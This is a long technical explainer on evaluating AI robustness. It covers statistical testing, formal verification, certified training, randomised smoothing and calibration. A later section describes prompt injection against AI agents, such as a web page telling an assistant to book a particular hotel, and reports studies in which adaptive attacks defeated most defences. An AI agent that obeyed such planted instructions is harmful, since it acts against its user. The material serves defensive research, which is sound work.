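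Testing continues after release. Moving a model to a smaller chip can mean rounding its numbers more coarsely, so developers should check that it still meets the thresholds. They must regularly collect data from actual use and test the model on it against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If a model keeps learning in use, they have to test it on both old and new data, since adapting to new data may make it perform worse on the old.

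### Inside and outside the domain

The draft separates robustness within the domain from robustness outside it. Its main example is again the speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English are unusual but still belong to the domain. Austrian German, which has its own words and pronunciation, lies outside it.

A failure inside the domain is a defect because the developers said the system would work there, while a poor result outside it is mainly information for users. For example, the developers can test the recogniser on Austrian speakers without committing to support Austrian German, and a hotel in Salzburg can use the results to know what to expect.

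The boundary between in-domain and out-of-domain is less clear when only the mix of inputs changes. One clause of the draft classifies familiar data in new proportions as out-of-domain, while another discusses distribution shift under in-domain robustness. An evaluator can avoid the problem by including the proportions in the definition of the domain.

### Five kinds of measure

The draft describes its measures in words. The table gives simple mathematical forms of them.

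| Measure | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | D = A₀ − A₁ | Pass if D is below the threshold |
| Failure rate in a targeted test | F = failures ÷ test cases | Pass if F is below the threshold |
| Statistical reliability | P(violation) < critical probability | Pass if true |
| Separability | smallest harmful change ≥ g ÷ L | Comparing models only |
| Curvature (for a plane curve) | f″ ÷ (1 + f′²)^(3/2) | Comparing models only |

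In the first row, A₀ is accuracy in normal conditions and A₁ is accuracy in changed ones. A drop of ten points means more for some models than for others, so in their tests on altered images, Saxena and colleagues also divided the drop by the accuracy each model gains from seeing the image. Molmo2-8B, one of the models they tested, answered 88.4% of questions correctly with the pictures and 40.0% without them, a gain of 48.4 points. The most harmful alteration lowered its accuracy by 33.9 points, or 70% of that gain. The average over all the alterations was only 4.4%, so a threshold on the average would be a poor check on the worst case.

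Separability concerns how far an input has to move before the answer changes. If g is the gap between the model's score for its chosen answer and its score for the runner-up, and L is the most that this gap can change per unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than g/L can alter the answer. For example, if g is 6 and L is 3, no change smaller than 2 can alter it. But evaluators usually have to estimate L from a sample of points, which may miss the place where the gap changes fastest.

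Using curvature to measure robustness assumes that a robust model's outputs form a simple, gently curving surface. In the formula, f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of the curve. A straight line has zero curvature however steep it is, but a small change in input still changes the output a lot when the line is steep. This may be one reason not to treat curvature as an absolute score.

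### A performance drop and its margin of error

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports a simple case. The small language model Qwen2.5-7B answered 90% of 300 science questions correctly in their original wording and 84% after another model had paraphrased them. The drop is 6 percentage points, but another 300 questions would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference gives:

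standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 300 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.027

95% confidence interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.027 ≈ 0.006 to 0.114

The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to 11 points. This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although they are answers to the same questions. An evaluator who counts individual changes can do better. Suppose paraphrasing turned 24 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, a net loss of 18. Then:

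standard error = √(24 + 6 − 18² ÷ 300) ÷ 300 ≈ 0.018

The interval narrows to between 2.5 and 9.5 points. The draft's rule compares only the measured drop with the threshold, so the model would pass if the threshold were 8 points, even though a drop of 9 points would be consistent with the data. ISO's 2021 overview calls for an appropriate statistical test at this step. A cautious evaluator would require the whole interval to lie below the threshold.

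Counting individual changes also reveals instability that the net drop in accuracy doesn't show. If 24 answers changed from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, the drop would be zero. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that mild damage to images could raise accuracy, partly through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones.

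### Three thousand cases without a failure

A statistical reliability test asks whether the probability of failure is below a critical level. In the simplest version, the system must get through a set number of cases without failing once. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of getting through n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs enough cases that a system at exactly that rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

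0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, which gives 2,995 cases

Even a system that fails once in 2,000 inputs, half the allowed rate, would pass this test only about 22% of the time. The evaluator can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then needs about 4,740 cases.

The test cases also have to be independent. If an evaluator photographs 100 streets 30 times each, and the detector tends to succeed or fail on a whole street, the 3,000 photographs count as closer to 100 independent cases. If the detector then makes no errors, the evaluator can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 3%.

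The result holds only if the test inputs are drawn from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use. Suppose a detector fails on 5% of rainy pictures and on no others. If 1% of the test pictures are rainy, the detector fails on 1 picture in 2,000 overall and may well pass. In a city where 20% of pictures are rainy, it would fail on 1 in 100, ten times the rate of 1 in 1,000 that the test was supposed to rule out.

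Testing for much rarer failures takes far more cases, about three million for a rate of one in a million. The draft mentions a shortcut called multi-level splitting, in which evaluators first estimate how often random perturbations bring the model part of the way to a failure. They then generate more cases from the ones that did, estimate how often the new cases go further, and multiply the probabilities. Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million, and a few thousand samples per stage may be enough. The estimate depends on how the evaluators generate the perturbations, and ISO notes that such methods can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee that none exist.

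### Testing without the right answers

Someone has to supply the correct answer for each of those 3,000 cases, which can be expensive. Metamorphic testing avoids this by altering an input in a way that should have a known effect and comparing the model's two responses. In CheckList, a method for testing language models that the draft cites, the evaluator might swap neighbouring letters or add a random web address to a social media post, neither of which should change how the model classifies it. If the evaluator adds a positive phrase to a review, the model's confidence that the review is positive should not fall noticeably. The failure rate F in the table is the share of cases in which the model does not respond as expected.

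A model that gives every input the same answer would pass every stability test, so metamorphic tests can only supplement tests of correctness. ISO's 2021 overview likewise notes that a stable system may not be robust.

Simulation can provide scenes that are too rare or dangerous to collect, such as a child running in front of a car, and the people who design the scenes already know the correct output for each one. But simulated inputs may be easier than real ones, as computer-generated children's speech was for Whisper. TS 25058 therefore also includes field trials for systems whose working conditions may differ from the test conditions.

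### How recent models cope with rewording and faults

For their main results, Romanou and colleagues gave eight language models questions from six multiple-choice tests, with superficial changes that should not affect the right answer. An AI judge checked 2,400 of the riskiest changes and found that five had damaged the meaning. The table shows four of the models. Each figure is the largest drop within a group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the six tests.

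| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding around the question | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. Typos and spacing affected every model, though the typo test was severe because each word had a 50% chance of containing a typo. For Claude Opus 4.5, runs of extra spaces were worse than typos. Having it write out its reasoning reduced its average drop in score only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. On a programming test, splitting words in the instructions made open models fail almost completely, because they copied the split words into their code. The two commercial models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

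A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the 34 models it covers lost accuracy on paraphrased questions, but that their ranking stayed largely the same. These findings are compatible because the 63% includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places.

Some of the sensitivity to wording that models appear to show comes from how their answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 versions of the instructions. Under a rigid scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.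 Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust to rewording than researchers had believed.

Their evidence supports this for average accuracy, but less clearly for individual answers. In a sample that people checked by hand, the model was either right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12 on 73% of questions. On the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the wording. The same was true of almost half the questions in a set of difficult science questions. A user who asks a question only once may care more about this inconsistency than about a stable average.

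Judge models also add uncertainty. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge can disagree with itself on an identical prompt, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low consistency when researchers reworded the judge's instructions. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the original wording several times to measure how much the results vary without any rewording. Romanou and colleagues ran each case only once. They attribute roughly half of the variation in correctness to superficial changes for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, but they treat these figures as upper limits.

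AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, also have to cope with faults in those tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistance and customer service. They measured robustness as accuracy in changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored near 1 when tools failed or changed their data format, but some still did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the task.

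*OccuBench* (2026) reports less favourable results under faults. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of tasks in normal conditions but only 53.9% when tools returned incomplete data without an error message. Nine models averaged 62.6% with obvious errors such as timeouts and 53.4% with silent faults. An agent can retry after an error message, but without one it has to notice that data is missing. The two studies' results probably differ partly because they tested different faults.

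### Passing by narrowing the test

Under all these standards, the developer chooses the domain and the thresholds, and so can pass by choosing a narrow domain. If a speech recogniser does badly with children, the developer can declare it a product for adults, which excludes the children's results from the in-domain assessment. The choice of measure matters too. Molmo2-8B would easily meet a 10% limit on its average loss, but its worst loss was seven times that.

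A speech recogniser can reasonably be limited to a narrow domain. One built for air traffic control does not need to recognise toddlers' speech, and if the developer states this limit honestly, buyers know where not to use the system. Problems arise when a developer tests a recogniser on adults and then sells it to a school, where most of the speakers are children.

The standards offer some protection. Under the draft, developers must set thresholds before the test, justify them, use data that represents the domain and explain any division of the results into parts. The 2021 overview adds that stakeholders can approve the criteria. Monitoring is probably the strongest safeguard, because developers have to check that the inputs in use still match the domain they tested, and so should notice if children start using the recogniser.

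However, developers who set no threshold at the outset may choose one during development, after measuring the model's performance, and may also adjust the domain then. The 2021 workflow includes changing the metrics as one possible response to a failed test. Neither document requires outside approval.

Developers can also repeat a test until the system passes. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 2,995 cases without a failure. If its developer draws a fresh set of cases after each failed attempt, the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 64%, and a buyer who sees only the successful report cannot tell that earlier attempts failed. The testing protocol in the 2021 overview includes record-keeping, so a buyer can ask for the results of every run. Better still, the buyer can test the system on examples from its own customers that the developer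 has never seen.

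## Inputs chosen by an attacker, and what can be proved about them

Statistical tests of robustness assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. An attacker can make that assumption false. Suppose a bank's cheque reader misreads one cheque in 100,000, and the bank handles 1,000 cheques a day. With honest customers, the reader makes about one error every hundred days. But a fraudster who finds a cheque that it reads as a larger amount than is written can print that cheque as often as they like, and the reader will probably make the same mistake every time.

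Expected error is R = Σ p(x) · e(x), where p(x) is the frequency of input x and e(x) is the model's error on it. The fraudster controls p and can submit only cheques for which e is 1. The rarity of such cheques protects the bank only if nobody can find them. Searching for one is usually much faster than waiting for one to turn up by chance, because each response from the model can help the fraudster choose the next attempt.

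The fraudster's cheque is an adversarial input, one designed to make a model err. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2013, when they found that changes too small for people to notice could alter an image classifier's output. Wang and colleagues distinguish robustness to such inputs from robustness to accidental damage, such as blur or snow. Evaluators mostly measure robustness to accidental damage with benchmarks. For adversarial inputs, they look for the smallest change that causes an error, or try to prove that no change below a certain size can cause one.

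### Local robustness

A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, within distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. In words, no input within ε of x gets a different label. For images, researchers often write ε as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning that every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by up to 8. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values. Far too many images lie within even that small distance to test each one, but a proof can cover them all together.

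As with stability tests, a model can satisfy this property and still give wrong answers.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is the international standard on proving such properties. Like the draft standard on statistical tests, it distinguishes stability, where the output should stay the same, from sensitivity, where the output may vary within limits. (A note on sensitivity reverses the meaning by describing a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs" when the input changes are informative.) Local robustness is a stability property. Developers can ask a closed question about it, such as whether the label stays the same for all input changes up to 8/255, or an open one, such as how large an input change can be without changing the label.

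The standard also distinguishes local properties from global ones. A local property covers inputs close to one sample input. An example is that a photograph of a car keeps the label "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, which guarantees nothing about other photographs. A global property holds for every possible input. ISO/IEC consider global properties practical where each input has a meaning, as in a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. An engineer can state a valid range for another aircraft's speed, but not for the 500th pixel in a picture of a car.

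An attempt to verify a property can end in three ways:

- a proof that the property holds;
- a counterexample, which is an input that violates it;
- an inconclusive result, because the method was too imprecise or ran out of time.

### A proof by intervals

Take a tiny network with two inputs, one hidden unit h and a score s:

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = 2h − 1

The label is "positive" when s is above zero. For the input (1, 0), h and s are both 1, so the label is positive. Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network, instead of single numbers, to check whether the label stays positive when both inputs can change.

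| Quantity | Changes of up to 0.2 | Changes of up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| x₁ − x₂, and so h | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| s | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

For changes of up to 0.2, the score never falls below 0.2, which proves that all of the infinitely many inputs these changes can produce get a positive label. For changes of up to 0.3, the range of scores includes negative values, so the proof fails. A failed proof does not by itself show that the label can change, but here the counterexample (0.7, 0.3) shows that it can, because it gives h = 0.4 and s = −0.2.

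The largest safe distance therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues likewise describe verification as giving a lower bound on robustness and adversarial testing as giving an upper bound. The exact answer is easy to find in this network, because the lowest score within distance ε is 1 − 4ε, so the label is safe for every ε below 0.25.

Inconclusive results arise because interval arithmetic doesn't track how quantities depend on one another. Suppose two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both equal max(0, x₁), and the score is h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. The units cancel, so the score is always 0.1. But if x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3, interval arithmetic treats the units as if they could vary independently, and it bounds the score only between −0.5 and 0.7. The attempt to prove that the score stays positive therefore fails, even though no counterexample exists.

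A verifier can deal with this by tracking each unit as a formula in the inputs, so that the two units cancel. It can also split the range of x₁ into smaller pieces and check each one, and in this example seven equal pieces are enough. Good verifiers do both, but in a large network the number of pieces can grow exponentially, so they have to work within a time limit.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

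*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

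The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in that set, within an average time limit of 20 minutes each. The permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 values in the picture. Each proof covers only one photograph, so the result does not show that the network is robust in general. Three verifiers settled all 186 cases about aircraft collision avoidance, where the networks have only five inputs, within about two minutes each. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

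Small networks can also be hard to verify. Another set of cases used two small vision transformers, with at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers, which are also the usual design for language models, have self-attention layers that relate each part of the input to all the others. ISO/IEC single out these layers as the hardest part to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, for changes of only 1/255. The comparison with the large classifier is somewhat unfair, because the organisers of the transformer set had removed the easy cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and this set has few cases with known counterexamples that could expose false proofs.

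Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times, and an unfinished tool called Agate 955 times. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so a case very close to the boundary may come out differently in practice. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

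### Training for robustness, and certified accuracy

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. Adversarial training reduces the loss under the worst change that an attacker could make:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

where y is the right answer and δ is the change. At every step, the training program searches for a harmful change to each example and then adjusts the parameters so that the model copes with it. The search has to continue throughout training. If the developers instead prepare a fixed collection of altered examples in advance, the model learns to handle those and remains vulnerable to others.

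Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, since a better search may find changes that the training program missed. Certified training replaces or supplements the search with interval bounds like those in the worked example. The model then learns to keep even its worst possible score on the correct side of zero, which also makes the later proof easier.

Kaulen used a mixture of both to train image classifiers for the 2026 competition. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove local robustness. CIFAR-10 has small images of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and TinyImageNet has 200 kinds.

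| Images and permitted change | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

These are among the best results for provably robust classifiers, but they are well short of what most products would need. Faster verifiers would not help much at 8/255, because certified accuracy would still be below 37% even if every undecided case were robust. The classifier gets roughly another 20% of the images right, but a small change to any of them can make it misclassify that image.

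### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large to verify directly, developers can use randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm mathematical footing in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the winning label has probability p, which is above one half. The label of the smoothed system then cannot change for any alteration shorter than

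R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.64.

The guarantee holds because noisy copies of two nearby inputs look much alike. If the input moves by a distance d, the probability of the winning label is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This lower bound is 74% at a distance of 0.32 and falls to 50% at 0.64, where another label might win.

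This distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, not a limit on each value separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 0.64, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.012 each (roughly 3/255).

The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or design, but every answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs. The system also has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise.

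### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Robust training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Classifiers trained without regard to robustness can exceed 95% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The classifier trained to withstand changes of 2/255 gets 83.5% of them right, and the one trained for 8/255 gets 57.2%.

A robust model must lose some accuracy when inputs with different right answers lie close together. Suppose a model must decide whether a measurement is above 10, and must also give the same answer if the measurement changes by up to 0.1. It has to treat 9.96 and 10.04 alike, so it gets one of them wrong. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues constructed a less obvious task in which any classifier that is accurate enough must be vulnerable to small changes to its input.

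Pictures of real objects may not be like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the gaps between classes in common image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). In CIFAR-10, even the closest pictures of different kinds of object differed by about 0.21 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 is about 0.03. So a classifier could in principle be perfectly accurate on these pictures and robust to such changes, although this does not show how to train one.

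Practical results also suggest that much of the trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness comes from the training methods and the amount of data, and less from the pictures themselves. In 2018, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier by Madry and colleagues got about 87% of ordinary pictures right and 46% under attack at 8/255. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 94% and 74%, using a much larger model and many artificial training pictures. The robustness figures come from attacks rather than proofs, so the true robustness may be lower. Among the provable classifiers, a wider network raised both standard and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by less than a point each. The trade-off is still real with present methods, and it is especially steep for provable ones.

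### Instructions hidden in text

Language models face a different kind of attack called prompt injection, in which a third party places an instruction in text that the model will read while working, such as a web page or an email. For example, an assistant asked to compare hotels might read a page containing an instruction to book a particular one. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. Prompt injection is most dangerous with AI agents, because they can send messages, delete files or spend money.

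Proofs of local robustness don't cover prompt injection, because they assume that the altered input is close to the original and that the output should stay the same. A hidden instruction can add whole paragraphs to a document, so the altered text can be far from the original. Distance is also a poor measure of meaning, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Developers can't require a fixed output either, because if a hotel changes the price on its page, the assistant's answer should change too. The assistant should use the information on the page and ignore the instructions, but nobody has found a formula that separates the two in all possible texts.

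Researchers have proved narrower things about text. One set of cases in the verification competition uses small classifiers of about 4,000 parameters for sentences such as medical questions or questions about whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then checks the classifier's output across a box of values that contains the numbers for many machine-made rewordings of the sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

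Work on complete language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested its method on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 samples, the method certified that the model's next word, or part of a word, would stay the same when the numbers representing the text moved within a radius of 0.002. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the calculation includes a safety factor that the researchers raised after checks with random samples and attacks exposed false certificates.

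### Defences against attackers who adapt

Without proofs, developers have to test their defences by attacking them, and the results depend heavily on who is attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but their tests used fixed lists of known attacks or fairly weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed a lot of computing power, and most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

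| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the trusted text, or repeating the user's request | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained on prepared attacks | 2% | 96% |

Detectors, which are separate, smaller models that screen text for attacks, did little better. Adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. In a subset of the scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. They conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and that the best possible result is that a determined attempt to break it fails.

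The defences in that study were mostly add-ons or specially trained research models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 leading models. Across 41 scenarios, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate an agent without the user noticing, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

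Attackers can try repeatedly, so a success rate of 0.5% per attempt can give them a much higher chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200). This figure is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent; people learn from their failures, and some scenarios are harder than others.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers

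OpenAI has applied adversarial training to this problem on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe training an attacking model and several defending models together, so that each side has to adapt to the other. The defending models are rewarded both for resisting attacks and for finishing the user's task, because a model that resisted attacks by ignoring everything it read would be useless. The attacking model found weaknesses in every earlier model of the GPT-5 series. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which the company described as its most robust model to prompt injection so far. Wallace and colleagues still say that robustness "remains far from solved".

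A test from November 2026 supports that assessment. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses several tools to do a task. The attacker can alter the last piece of information that a tool returns. An attack succeeds if the agent then takes one particular action unrelated to the user's request, with almost exactly the details the attacker specified. A group of cooperating AI agents gets up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each model withstood when Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker.

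| Model under attack | Withstood 150 attempts | Withstood all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more robust than the others, but its score depends on the attacker. When each of three weaker Gemini models attacked it, it withstood 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios, so a developer who tested it only with those attackers would have reported a perfect result. Older tests are also no longer informative. When researchers replay attacks from the public competition, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time.

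The results probably overstate the risk to a finished product, because Google's models ran without their usual defences. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker with 25 attempts per scenario succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. Most of the attacker's goals in the main test were also harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model may refuse a plainly harmful action even after an attacker has misled it, and they wanted to measure only whether the model followed an instruction it should have ignored. They point out that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful action.

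They recommend several layers of defence, not just a more robust model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for this. An automated attacker that learned from its failures made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from systems with nine different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code. It checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

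The filter's task was presumably fairly easy, because a program can search for a secret that its developers already know. Ordinary code can enforce other simple rules too. An email assistant without permission to delete messages cannot delete them, whatever it has read. But if the assistant must be able to send email, code cannot easily check whether the user wanted a particular message sent.

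## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back to a person

No test or proof covers every input a system will meet, so part of the system has to detect when the model's output is unreliable and pass the case to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler program. In its draft on statistical tests, ISO counts this as a way to achieve robustness. For example, if a speech recogniser passes unclear recordings to a typist, the whole system can be robust even though the model is not. Evaluators may then test how well the system detects unfamiliar inputs instead of how well the model handles them.

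### Confidence and distance

The easiest warning sign to obtain is low confidence. A classifier calculates a probability for each label, and the highest of these is its confidence. Another common score is the input's distance from the training data. Before choosing a label, a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers called features, and a detector can flag an input whose features are far from those of every training example.

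Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. A detector that scores below 50% tends to rate familiar inputs as more unusual than unfamiliar ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither confidence scores nor distance scores measure unfamiliarity. Low confidence means no label scores clearly above the others, which also happens with blurry pictures of familiar things. Distance depends on the features, and a network learns only those that help with its task. The researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, and a distance detector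 reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

### What 80% confidence means

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. To measure the gap, evaluators group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share correct | Gap |
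|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 90% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points

This model is right 76% of the time overall, so it could get an ECE of zero by giving 76% confidence for every answer, even though that would not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, therefore also discuss the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. The two also checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini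 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The models were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34%, when it was about 10%.

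Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with 25% confidence.

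Good calibration on quiz questions may not carry over to harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were valid and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 9, or 10%. Picking problems by their high estimates tends to select overestimates, which probably explains part of the gap. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, since the model settled 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

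### Choosing a threshold

The system can withhold any output whose confidence is below a threshold. C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in 1970, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* recounts (2026). It depends on what a mistake costs compared with withholding. Suppose a call centre takes spoken orders, a wrong order costs €50, and having a person check one costs €4. The system should act on its own only if

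(1 − p) × 50 < 4, which means p > 0.92

The model in the table would act on answers it is 95% confident in, at an apparent average cost of €2.50. But only 90% of those answers are right, so the average cost is actually €5, and having a person check them would be cheaper.

Developers can correct this without retraining the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods, including histogram binning, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy measured at that level. In this example, 95% becomes 90%, and the orders go to a person. In TS 25058, ISO (2024) also advises developers to calibrate confidence scores and check them on test data.

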